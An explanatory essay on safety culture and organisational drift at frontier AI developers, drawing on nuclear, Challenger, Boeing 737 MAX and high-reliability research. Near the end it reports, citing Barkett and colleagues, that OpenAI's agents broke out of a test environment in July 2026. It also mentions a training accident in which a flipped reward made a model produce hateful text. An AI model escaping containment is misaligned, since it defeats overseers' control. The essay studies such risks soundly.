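# Safety culture and organisational failure modes in the management of AI risk

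## What a safety culture is and what it does in an AI company

A safety culture is the set of shared values, habits and incentives that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety in practice. The term comes from the nuclear industry. Regulators, accident investigators and researchers later applied it to aviation, rail, oil and medicine, and in the 2020s some writers have applied it to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). They focus mainly on frontier developers, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose models. These firms have to decide, under pressure from close competitors, whether a system that nobody fully understands is fit to release. Given the same worrying test result, one firm might delay release and another might go ahead, in good part because their cultures differ.

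### Origin in the nuclear industry

In April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on the accident that year. It used the term again in 1988 but still did not clearly explain what it meant or how to assess it. INSAG tried to do both in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually called INSAG-4.

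INSAG-4 defines a safety culture as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, as an overriding priority, nuclear safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA has since widened the definition to cover protection and safety in general, in a 2016 version given in *Safety culture* (2019) from ICRPaedia, a radiological protection glossary. Under the INSAG-4 definition, a trivial fault deserves little attention and a grave one deserves enough to stop production. INSAG expected operators to state explicitly in their policy statements that safety could override production.

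The group divided safety culture into a framework, which managers provide, and the staff's response to it. The framework includes clear lines of authority, enough people to do safety work without undue haste, internal units that oversee safety and report to senior management, and pay that does not depend on output alone. The group wanted staff to respond with a "questioning attitude", a rigorous and prudent approach, and communication. Before a task, workers should ask questions such as "What can go wrong?" and whether they know enough to proceed. Good practices would not be enough if people applied them mechanically. The group expected every organisation to reply "But this is what we do already", so it attached a long set of questions for self-examination.

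### Climate, policy and technical safety work

Safety climate is what staff say in surveys about how their workplace treats safety. It gives a measurable but surface-level picture of the safety culture, and the two can differ. If nine in ten engineers at a developer tick a box to say they would feel free to object to a launch, that is a finding about climate. Evidence about the culture would include whether anyone has objected in the week of a launch and whether the date moved. Writers on the subject use the two terms loosely, so readers may need to check which one a given survey or audit measured.

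Written policy is a surface part of a safety culture. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), a chapter of a report on aviation hazards, follows the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein in dividing culture into four layers: assumptions that people have learned from experience, values they derive from those assumptions, practices, and visible artefacts. Artefacts, which include policy documents, are the easiest layer to change, and assumptions are the hardest.

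The most important artefact at a frontier developer is its frontier safety framework, a published policy that states which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores these documents from twelve companies. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or lower for risk culture. Anthropic and Amazon got 50% for "tone from the top", while Google DeepMind got 10%. xAI, whose framework commits to protecting whistleblowers, got 75% for speak-up culture. These scores assess only the written frameworks. A company might have good habits that it never wrote down, and a promise to protect whistleblowers requires little of the company until an employee relies on it. The low scores do show how little most developers have publicly promised about risk culture.

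Technical safety work is research and engineering on the model and the systems around it: training the model to refuse dangerous requests, building filters, running evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour), and red-teaming (attacking the system to find its weaknesses). A firm can be very good at all of this and still have a poor safety culture. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, ask what use a red-team audit is if leaders routinely ship products that fail it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe the reverse problem of "safetywashing", in which a company advertises its dedication to safety while few of its researchers work on it, or presents a gain in general ability as a gain in safety.

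### Reason's parts of a safety culture

The British psychologist James Reason thought the IAEA's definition described an ideal but not how to reach it. In *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), he divided safety culture into parts that managers could build, each depending on the next.

Reason started from the fact that accidents are rare. When nothing goes wrong for years, people stop being afraid, and the only substitute for fear is information: reports of errors and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not), and regular checks on the state of the system. If an organisation's managers and operators have that knowledge, it has an *informed culture*, which Reason equates with a safety culture. People can care about a hazard and still lack this knowledge. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that helped to decide which American patients should get extra care. Its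 developers were worried about bias, but they introduced it unknowingly by using past spending as a stand-in for illness. Black patients spend less on health care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated how sick they were.

The people closest to the work have to supply much of the information, often about their own mistakes, so the organisation needs a *reporting culture*. OpenAI researchers once accidentally flipped the sign of a reward while tidying their code, and a model they were training to be helpful learned overnight to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. Hendrycks and colleagues use the episode as an example of an AI accident. It is also an example of reporting, because outsiders know about it from the researchers' own account.

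People will not report problems if they expect to be punished for it, but they will not respect a system that forgives everything. A *just culture* therefore protects honest mistakes but not reckless conduct. An engineer who misconfigures a filter should be able to report it the same day without fear of punishment, but an engineer who switches off monitoring to meet a deadline should not expect the same protection.

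In a *flexible culture*, control passes in an emergency from the usual hierarchy to whoever knows most about the problem, and returns afterwards. At an AI company, for example, the on-call engineer might be able to take a misbehaving model offline without first getting a vice-president's approval.

A *learning culture* draws the right conclusions from this information and makes large changes when they are needed. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote a short story about a company without one. In it, a hacker uses the company's model to get further into a bank's network than anyone had before. The company blocks that particular kind of help but changes nothing else. When its chief risk officer asks to delay the next model, the chief executive answers that the last warning "turned out to be fine".

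Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, also argued that culture matters most in systems that already have many safeguards. He pictured each safeguard as a slice of Swiss cheese. An accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up, which is unlikely if the holes are unrelated. Because the safeguards are spread across the organisation, only something equally widespread can weaken them all, and culture is the most likely candidate. A poor culture can produce more front-line mistakes, leave longer-lasting gaps in equipment and training and, worst in Reason's view, let people tolerate gaps they already know about. For example, shortly before Barings Bank collapsed in 1995, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in Singapore, "but there was always something else more pressing", as the group treasurer later said.

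AI developers use similar layers of defence, with refusal training, filters, monitoring and limits on access. Hendrycks and colleagues count safety culture as one more slice. On Reason's account that is a mistake, because culture affects the number of holes in all the other slices. Kroll and colleagues object that the Swiss cheese model treats failures as random. This is a fair criticism of the popular version, but less fair to Reason, who argued in 1998 that a bad culture makes failures non-random.

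### Westrum's three types

Reason's parts are a guide to what a manager should build. Ron Westrum, an American sociologist, was more interested in telling organisations apart, and in 1988 he sorted them by how they handle information, especially signs of trouble. Westrum thought leaders set the type, because staff see what their leaders reward and adjust to it. The table follows the version in *Westrum's Organisational Cultural Typologies* and includes Westrum's account of what preoccupies leaders in each type.

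| Type | Leaders' preoccupation | People who bring bad news | What a failure leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathological | Personal power | "Shot" | Scapegoating |
| Bureaucratic | Rules and departmental turf | Neglected | Justice |
| Generative | The mission | Trained | Inquiry |

The "no bad news" culture that Kroll and colleagues describe is close to the pathological type. In AI firms, they write, managers sideline research on harms, send findings through lawyers and press officers, and treat dangers as reputational problems. Their main example is Meta, where the chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News". The room's name is weak evidence, but the testimony of former employee Frances Haugen is stronger. She said the company systematically ignored its own researchers' findings that Instagram's algorithms were harming the mental health of teenage girls.

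*Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), a set of interviews with practitioners, includes an example of the bureaucratic type. A systems engineer complained that other engineers did not share all the details with a safety team because they did not consider systems engineers "technical enough". The information stopped at the boundary between departments, but nobody was hiding a scandal. Other interviewees described practices closer to the generative type, including bonuses for staff who submitted documents describing hazards.

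One company can contain all three types, since a research group and a legal department may handle bad news differently. Westrum has also cautioned that good information flow helps an organisation reach its goals, whatever they are, and that safety may not be the first of them. An AI developer can be open, quick and free of office politics, and use those qualities to ship sooner. The evidence on whether any of these types predicts accidents is mixed.

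### Inside a frontier developer

Developers are organised differently, but the same main parts recur. Research teams design and train the models. Product teams turn trained models into something customers can use, and are responsible for revenue and launch dates. Safety teams study how models misbehave, run evaluations and build safeguards; at some firms they sit inside research and at others they report separately. Security teams protect the company's systems and the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and could be stolen. A risk committee, or an officer with the same job, checks the evidence against the frontier safety framework and advises the executives who decide. The board of directors sits above the executives. In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed an idea taken from finance and medicine, that every developer should appoint a chief risk officer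 and an internal audit team reporting directly to the board.

Between the plan to train a model and its life after release, culture has several chances to affect what happens.

1. *Whether to train.* In the story by Hendrycks and colleagues the risk officer warns, before training starts, that the next model could make hacking much easier. The other executives reply that competitors do less and that the safeguards will be better by release. Outnumbered, the officer signs.
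2. *How to test.* Someone decides which evaluations to run, how hard the testers should try to draw out a dangerous ability, and how many days they get. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), on a method of hazard analysis for AI, includes a case in which a badly designed safety filter could result from an analyst not having enough time to review the dataset before launch.
3. *What a result means.* A score just under a threshold can count as a pass, or as a reason to test again. Much depends on whether the team asks for proof that the model is dangerous or proof that it is safe.
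4. *Whether to use the model internally.* Staff may start working with a model well before customers do. Since no launch is involved, this decision can slip through with little discussion.
5. *Whether to release it, and to whom.* The risk committee's advice meets the launch date here. Kroll and colleagues list safety reviews without a veto among the signs of bad incentives in AI companies.
6. *What to do about surprises after release.* A team can patch the one behaviour that made the news, or ask why its tests missed it.

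A frontier safety framework may have rules for most of these points, but those rules leave a good deal to judgement. People must still decide what counts as enough testing, for example, and they make such decisions with a deadline in mind.

### Why AI is a harder setting

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk and policy, described the obstacles to building a safety culture in AI in *Safety culture for AI is important, but isn't going to be easy* (2023), a post that summarises a longer manuscript. He thinks culture comes before most other measures, because companies that do not care about safety turn audits and standards into box-ticking. But AI mostly lacks the conditions in which other industries built their safety cultures.

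A safety culture usually needs agreement about what the risks are, and AI has little. It also helps if workers face the danger themselves, as pilots do, but most harm from an AI model would be rare, or in the future, or fall on people its developers will never meet. Older industries reinforce their cultures with checklists and drills for known hazards, and Manheim doubts that most AI risks lend themselves to this. AI's norms come partly from academia, where openness is a virtue and few researchers think about the risks of their own work, and partly from start-ups that like to "move fast and break things". Companies were also not hiring people for their interest in safety, and managers cannot build a safer culture with staff who do not want one. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, another post, raises a similar worry and describes the commitment of the leaders and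 of the best capabilities researchers (those who make models more powerful) as necessary but not sufficient.

Some of this list is out of date. The published frameworks now give companies a partly shared set of dangers, including help for malicious users and loss of control over AI systems. But it is harder to agree on how likely a danger is than on what to call it, and a team needs to agree on likelihood when it chooses between a launch date and another month of tests. Developers are still just as distant from the people they might harm, which is probably the most serious item on the list.

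Older industries are imperfect models of safety culture. Manheim's manuscript presents the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, as the prototype: investigators criticised the culture as well as the equipment, and public pressure forced reforms. A reader of the post replied that industries seem to adopt a safety mindset only after a loss, usually of life, and that Chernobyl and Fukushima both came after those reforms. Three Mile Island fits the first point poorly, since the reader could find no deaths attributed to it, but the later accidents are at least a warning that one country's reforms do not protect a whole industry. A company can also have a poor safety culture in an industry famous for a good one, such as aviation. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recounts how Boeing's culture led to irresponsible decisions and unsafe designs.

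Kroll and colleagues offer the best counter-argument to the pessimists, which is that software companies already have something like a safety culture and use it every day. Site reliability engineering keeps large internet services running although they are complex and constantly changing. Its main tool is the error budget, the amount of downtime a service is allowed. If a company promises 99.9% availability, the service can be down for about 130 minutes in a 90-day quarter. Product teams may launch new features until outages have used up that allowance, and then launches wait. Leaders can often override the rule, but the discipline deliberately makes this difficult and requires a written review afterwards. Engineers in these companies also routinely rehearse disasters and write post-mortems.

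It is less clear how far the precedent extends. An outage is easy to measure and immediately costs the company money, so the company has its own reasons to keep the rule. Reliability engineers also accept "the right amount" of failure, which is sensible for downtime but not for a catastrophe. Kroll and colleagues concede most of this, and say that where safety conflicts with a firm's interests, the pressure has to come from outside, for instance from regulators. Their example is therefore a reply to Manheim on habits but not on motive.

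### What a culture cannot do

The same writers warn against expecting too much of culture. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey's remark that engineers talk about culture as if it were an operating system to be installed. They say culture affects which safety actions people can take, understand and regard as legitimate, but does not carry those actions out. Their example is a junior pilot who overrides a senior one. Culture makes the attempt thinkable, but whether the override holds depends on the organisation having already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one.

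In an AI company, the equivalent of the junior pilot might be an evaluator who says the night before a launch that the tests are incomplete. In a good safety culture, she can say this without being ridiculed. But the launch will be postponed only if someone with the power to postpone it agreed beforehand that incomplete tests mean delay. Otherwise she has to argue the point that night with people who have a product to ship. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), which examines how breaches of safety norms come to seem normal, adds that even a strong internal culture needs independent oversight from outside.

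This seems to contradict Reason, who believed that a safety culture can be engineered. Social scientists dispute whether culture is something an organisation *has* or something it *is*. Reason sided with the managers, who say "has", because he thought that nobody can change adults' values to order, whereas practices can be changed and beliefs tend to follow. Kroll and colleagues also recommend many practices, but they deny that introducing a practice has a predictable effect. *From Silos to Systems* gives the example of hazard analysis, which might help to build a safety culture, but which a company will adopt properly only if it already values safety enough to pay for it. For someone building a culture, both positions lead to much the same work, namely changing powers, incentives and routines. They differ on how soon to believe that the work has succeeded, and Kroll and colleagues' advice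 to wait longer is safer.

The report borrows the term *anti-pattern* from software engineering to mean a common organisational practice that looks reasonable but repeatedly undermines risk management. The term does not cover a single bad decision, or fraud, which does not look reasonable to anyone who knows of it. One example is hazard analysis done for show. A consultant in the 2022 interviews complained that some organisations carry out hazard analyses mainly to placate their newer recruits. These organisations have reason to continue, because the analyses make the recruits happier and leave a file that an auditor would find in order. A sign of this anti-pattern is that nobody can name a design or launch date that one of the analyses changed.

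## How competent organisations drift towards disaster

People who follow an anti-pattern usually believe they are being sensible. Investigators of several famous disasters have found the same pattern across whole organisations. Experienced staff held regular reviews, kept careful records and approved a series of individually defensible steps that together led to people's deaths.

The best-understood example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. On 28 January 1986, hot gas leaked past the two rubber O-rings that should have sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters for NASA, had argued that the weather was too cold to launch.

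### Two explanations of the *Challenger* launch

At the time, most people concluded that NASA's managers had knowingly taken a risk to keep to the schedule. The shuttle programme was short of public money and relied on fees for carrying commercial satellites, so every delay cost it income. On this view, the managers ignored the engineers and broke NASA's own rules on passing safety concerns upwards. Sociologists call this the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers break a rule when they expect the gain to outweigh the likely penalty. If the model is right, heavier penalties should prevent disasters.

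In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1998) found the evidence for the rational choice model suggestive but thin. A few well-known cases fit it. Executives in the American electrical equipment industry admitted that they had known their price-fixing was illegal, and Ford's managers weighed the cost of redesigning the Pinto against a monetary value for the lives that would be lost with the existing design. But a study of seventeen cases of misconduct by public bodies found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two, and interviews with managers gave little sign that they think much about penalties.

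Vaughan herself started from the calculator model and chose *Challenger* as an example of misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she describes picking the three most controversial alleged rule violations for close study and finding, in the thirteenth month of the project, that all three complied with NASA's rules. The official investigators had misunderstood the agency's language. For example, they were angry that a manager had repeatedly "waived" a launch constraint on the boosters, which they took to mean that he had ignored it. At NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review before a flight, and a waiver was the signed record that the review had taken place and justified an exception.

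Vaughan concluded that the disaster was a mistake rather than misconduct. Mistakes of this kind are harder to prevent than misconduct, because honest managers and stiff penalties will not stop them. She still thinks that people should answer for the harm they do. But if an organisation replaces them and changes nothing else, their successors will work under the same pressures.

### How a breach becomes normal

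Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which people gradually come to accept a breach of a safety norm as normal because nothing bad has followed. She reconstructed nearly ten years of decisions about the space shuttle's boosters from NASA's own documents and found the same sequence launch after launch.

1. Engineers inspect the boosters after a flight and find damage to an O-ring. The design allowed for none, so they treat it as a sign of danger.
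2. The group responsible for the boosters formally records a higher risk.
3. The group looks for the cause, makes a repair, runs tests and calculates how much damage the joint could tolerate.
4. On that evidence, it reclassifies the damage as an "acceptable risk".
5. The shuttle flies and comes back. The group's limit is now a precedent, and engineers judge the next damaged ring by that limit instead of by the original design.

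Nobody in this sequence ignores a warning, and every step is properly documented, but the amount of damage considered normal grows each time the sequence repeats. There were few clear signals that might have interrupted the process. Most flights returned with undamaged boosters, and when damage did occur, it seemed to have a local cause that was unlikely to recur, so people were used to damage by the time it became frequent.

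The group knew the joints were holding but not why, and finding out would have required a long halt in flights. Concern about cost and schedule kept the group from asking for one. Vaughan stresses that this pressure affected engineers as much as managers, mostly without anyone giving an order. NASA's many procedures added to the problem, because people who had followed every rule felt sure they had reached the right answer.

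Outsiders did not step in because of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Division of labour and reporting lines kept safety information from people who could have acted on it, even though no one was hiding it. NASA had a demanding system of reviews before each flight, in which people from other parts of the agency challenged the engineers' reasoning. But by the time a risk assessment reached the highest review, a thick pile of charts and a day of argument had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes. Senior reviewers could question only what the group told them. External inspectors were more independent, but they visited rarely and heard only about problems that NASA's engineers had already labelled serious.

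Before publishing, Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed. Only Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had fought hardest against the launch, objected to her interpretation. "You make us sound like puppets," he said. He had a point, because an account of how everyone came to share a belief does not easily explain the people who resisted it. Vaughan also softens some of the early dissent. She points out that in 1977 Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, said that leaving the joint *unchanged* was unacceptable and listed ways to improve it, whereas the official report implied that he had called the joint itself unacceptable. Yet a memo that Ray drafted in January 1979 described Thiokol's position on the joint as "completely unacceptable", and *An Accident Rooted in History* (Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, 1986) reports that nobody has found a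 reply. The agreement that Vaughan describes came later, after some engineers had objected without success.

### The night before the launch

By January 1986, different people at NASA knew different things about the joint. Since December 1982, the agency had recorded that the joint had no backup and that its failure could destroy the shuttle. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, had waived the launch constraint for six flights in a row. In another chapter, *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, the Presidential Commission found that the two senior officials responsible for the January launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told "everyone". The review papers for that launch did not mention the joint's O-rings.

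On the afternoon of 27 January, the forecast for launch time the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers had no flight experience near that temperature, and they advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). On an early telephone call, one NASA manager, Judson Lovingood, understood them to be recommending a delay and urged his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert the programme manager. Reinartz thought they were only raising questions that needed looking into. He later confirmed to the Commission that the decision not to take the matter higher was his.

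The main discussion that evening linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida by telephone. Vaughan describes how Thiokol's engineers, rushing to finish before expensive launch preparations began at midnight, sent their charts without checking them together. NASA managers found errors and criticised the analysis more harshly than usual. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion, muted the line, overruled their own engineers and returned with a recommendation to fly. Nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at those sites had been expecting the launch to be stopped.

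No safety officer was on the line, and the Commission's *The Silent Safety Program* notes that no one had thought to invite one. No one showed how damage varied with temperature across all the earlier flights either. Two of the Commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, did this after the accident and found a plain link between cold and damage. Thiokol's engineers had the data all along. They went home expecting more damage to the rings, but only one of them expected a catastrophe.

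The Commission thought it very unlikely that the officials in charge would have launched if they had known all the facts. Vaughan is less confident that more information would have helped, because the recurring damage was widely known and any disagreement was about what it meant. Her reading better fits the evening before the launch, when NASA's managers heard the engineers' conclusion but treated it as a claim the engineers had to prove.

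### What 24 safe flights could show

NASA had flown 24 successful shuttle missions before it lost *Challenger*, and it took great comfort from them. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

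NASA could have learned very little from the flights about who was right. If every flight has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, and flights are independent, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴. The table adds three rates for comparison. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which the shuttle had two, and Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fair failure rate for a mature design. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer, gives the final record as two shuttles lost in 135 missions.

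| Chance of disaster per flight | Where the figure comes from | Chance of 24 safe flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA's managers | 0.9998 |
| 1 in 100 | Working engineers | 0.79 |
| 1 in 67.5 | The shuttle's final record | 0.70 |
| 1 in 25 | Two mature boosters, each failing 1 time in 50 | 0.38 |
| About 1 in 8.5 | Highest rate consistent with the record at the 95% level | 0.05 |

The record of 24 safe flights was only 1.27 times as likely if the managers' figure was right as if the engineers' was (0.9998 divided by 0.79). Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely should have moved only to about 56 to 44 in favour of the managers' figure. It would have taken about 300 safe flights to favour that figure by 20 to 1. The loss of the twenty-fifth flight was a thousand times more likely if the engineers' figure was right, which was enough to settle the matter.

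The last row gives the usual statistical upper bound, a failure rate of about 12%. At that rate, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen one time in twenty, so the record could not rule out a shuttle that failed about once every eight or nine flights. To support the managers' figure by the same standard, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, explains that serious accidents are generally too rare for an organisation to learn much from them, and too damaging for it to learn by trial and error.

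NASA had better evidence in the rings themselves. Feynman argued that if the danger was as high as 1 in 100, the flights ought to show troubles and near failures, and they did. Officials had taken these as reassurance. On one earlier flight, hot gas had eaten a third of the way to the centre of a ring. A test had shown that a ring would fail only when cut all the way to the centre, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under normal load. The engineers designed the beam not to crack at all, so there is no safety factor left.

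Past success is even weaker evidence of safety for a developer of AI models. The calculation assumes that *p* is the same every time. This was only roughly true of the shuttle, whose last flight took place in far colder weather than the others, and it is less true of a series of AI models. Each new model is a different system with its own *p*, and it often has abilities or access to tools that earlier models lacked. If the models had nothing in common, 24 safe releases would be no evidence about the twenty-fifth. In practice, successive models share training methods and safeguards, so the record has some value, but a company needs other evidence to judge how similar the models are. The record also tends to understate the risk if danger grows with ability, since an early model may have been harmless only because it was not capable of the harm.

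Developers have far more than 24 trials, because people hold millions of conversations with each model, and this helps with common failures. After a million independent conversations without a particular harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of that harm is about three in a million for that model in that use. But the conversations are not independent, because attackers learn from one another, and the bound does not apply to the next model.

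### The four mechanisms and the Boeing 737 MAX

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, by Emilio Barkett and three colleagues, reduces the research on Vaughan's idea to four mechanisms. *Production pressure* from schedules, rivals or revenue leads organisations to cut the time and friction that safety work adds. Eventually, people who want to wait have to prove that there is a danger, whereas previously those who wanted to proceed had to prove that there was none. *False assurance from past success* is the mistake of treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. *Structural secrecy* works as it did in NASA's reviews. *Erosion of independent oversight* happens when a regulator and the firms it regulates grow so used to cooperating that the regulator trusts the firms when it should be checking them.

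*Challenger* shows production pressure and false assurance most clearly. Barkett and colleagues illustrate the erosion of oversight with the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. In both crashes, software called MCAS acted on faulty sensor data and repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not override it in time.

When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing responded with a modified 737, the MAX, because a new aircraft would have taken longer and cost more. Regulators could then certify the MAX as a variant of the older plane, which spared airlines the expense of simulator training. But the MAX had larger engines, which changed the way it handled, and Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. At first MCAS played a small part in rare situations. During development Boeing gave it more power over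 the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, so that one fault could set it off, and each change was assessed as acceptable.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was responsible for checking those assessments, but Boeing employees acting as its representatives did much of the safety analysis. The agency trusted them after decades of mostly successful cooperation. Some FAA engineers raised concerns about the certification, but according to a Congressional investigation, FAA managers overruled them.

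The Boeing case fits the theory less neatly than *Challenger*. Barkett and colleagues insist that normalisation can happen without villains, but they also write that Boeing's engineers "knew the risks" and that the company overrode their concerns under commercial pressure. That is closer to the amoral calculator than anything Vaughan found at NASA. A company can probably calculate shrewdly about training costs while it drifts on safety, and a firm that looks for only one of these problems could miss the other.

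### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. Barkett and colleagues use the accident to illustrate structural secrecy. The operators' instruments gave conflicting readings, and they could not form an accurate picture of the reactor. Over the years, staff had got into the habit of handling small faults informally, without reporting or analysing them, because they could not treat every oddity as a crisis. Daily practice no longer matched the written procedures. Training covered the faults that people expected, which did not include this combination.

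Others in the industry had foreseen much of the accident. The presidential commission that investigated it, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, where operators made a similar mistake without serious consequences. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wrote a memo warning that the next such event could damage the core, and asked for new instructions to operators. Unlike the NASA engineers, whose managers heard their objection and overruled it, he was not overruled, but the company still had not sent out his warning by the time of the accident, so it never reached the control room.

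Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that most scholars do not see Three Mile Island as a case of drift. These scholars see it as a kind of accident that certain technologies will have sooner or later, however well people manage them.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that two features make a system prone to disaster. One is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. The other is *tight coupling*, which means that a change in one part spreads quickly to others, leaving little time or slack to stop it. Perrow thought that a system with both features would have accidents that nobody could have foreseen, and concluded that people should not build such systems where an accident would be catastrophic. Extra safety devices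 may only add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal added for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Another group of researchers, among them Karlene Roberts and Todd La Porte, began from the observation that some organisations run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations, and studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grids to see how they did it. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld later condensed the findings into five principles, which Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises for an AI audience:

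- *Preoccupation with failure.* Staff study near misses closely, and read a long quiet spell as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- *Reluctance to simplify.* The organisation hires people with different training and has them argue over what an odd event means.
- *Sensitivity to operations.* A small group always keeps a detailed picture of what the system is doing now.
- *Commitment to resilience.* Teams practise dealing with surprises, including ones for which no procedure exists.
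- *Under-specified structures.* Decisions go to whoever has the expertise, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations.

NASA's treatment of the O-rings broke at least the first two. Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the organisation around it cannot reach high reliability. His example is face recognition in a police officer's body camera, since an officer in a gunfight has no time to deal with false alarms.

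Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both schools. They find Perrow too pessimistic because he considers only one remedy, redundancy (adding backups), when engineers can also simplify a system, loosen its couplings or replace a dangerous material. Their case against the high-reliability researchers is stronger. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay its landings, and air traffic control deliberately keeps aircraft far apart, so neither is tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Safety is also nearly the whole purpose of air traffic control, so it is easy to put first. La Porte and a colleague wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which no developer of frontier AI could say.

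The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying how the United States controlled its nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The system had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, so it looked highly reliable, but in the archives Sagan found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, a wiring fault made the alarm sound as the signal for war, and an officer had to stop nuclear-armed fighters that were about to take off. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the history better. Defenders of high reliability theory can reply that the officer did stop the fighters. Still, the clean record was partly due to luck, and people who saw only the record could not tell how much.

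Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, describe an argument by Shrivastava and colleagues that may partly reconcile the two theories by applying each to a different stage in an organisation's life. At first the staff know and follow the procedures, and the organisation is as reliable as La Porte's examples. Then people find quicker ways of working, and practice slowly departs from procedure. This does no harm until an emergency or a special mission suddenly requires everyone to act in close coordination again. They no longer can, and the result is the kind of accident that Perrow described. On this view, high-reliability habits can slow the drift.

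The American navy's SUBSAFE programme suggests that an organisation can resist drift for a very long time. The navy set it up in 1963, after losing the submarine *Thresher*, to guarantee that hulls stay watertight. According to *Reflections on safety*, no SUBSAFE-certified submarine has ever sunk, whereas the *Scorpion*, which was uncertified partly because of schedule pressure, sank in 1968. This is good evidence for strict routines, but engineers understand a watertight hull much better than anyone understands a large AI model.

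An AI developer has a lot of interactive complexity and cannot reduce it much soon, but it has more control over coupling. It can nearly always delay a launch by a month, and it can require a human to approve an AI agent's actions before they take effect. Under production pressure, organisations tend to give up this kind of slack first.

### The same mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms are now at work at once in frontier developers, whereas each of the older cases mainly shows one or two. They also consider the developers worse placed than NASA or Boeing, because these firms are not much more than ten years old and understand their systems less well than Boeing understood the 737. Some parts of this argument have better evidence than others.

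*Production pressure* is plausible, given the competition between a handful of firms and the rivalry between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues also claim that the burden of proof has shifted just as it did at NASA, so that people who urge caution have to prove their case. They cite four works for this, but three were published between 2014 and 2018, years before ChatGPT, and cannot show how firms decide on launches today.

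*False assurance* takes the form of trust in benchmarks and a history of uneventful releases. Each generation of models that causes no catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. The arithmetic of the shuttle flights supports this worry, and Barkett and colleagues add that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026. It is less certain that developers reason this way, since frontier safety frameworks exist partly to require new tests of each new model.

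The argument for *structural secrecy* is that safety teams, product teams and leaders have different information and incentives, so a finding by testers may never affect a decision. The main evidence is the public resignations of safety researchers, including that of Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that it put products ahead of safety. But Leike was a senior executive, so his complaint suggests that the leaders had heard the concern and still put products first, which looks more like production pressure than structural secrecy.

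Barkett and colleagues think the erosion of independent oversight may have gone furthest. Developers write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether their systems have passed, much as Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft. Expertise also builds up inside the companies, so outsiders fall further behind each year. The parallel is good, but "erosion" is an odd word for it, because the FAA had decades of experience and let its checks weaken, whereas AI has never had a comparable regulator.

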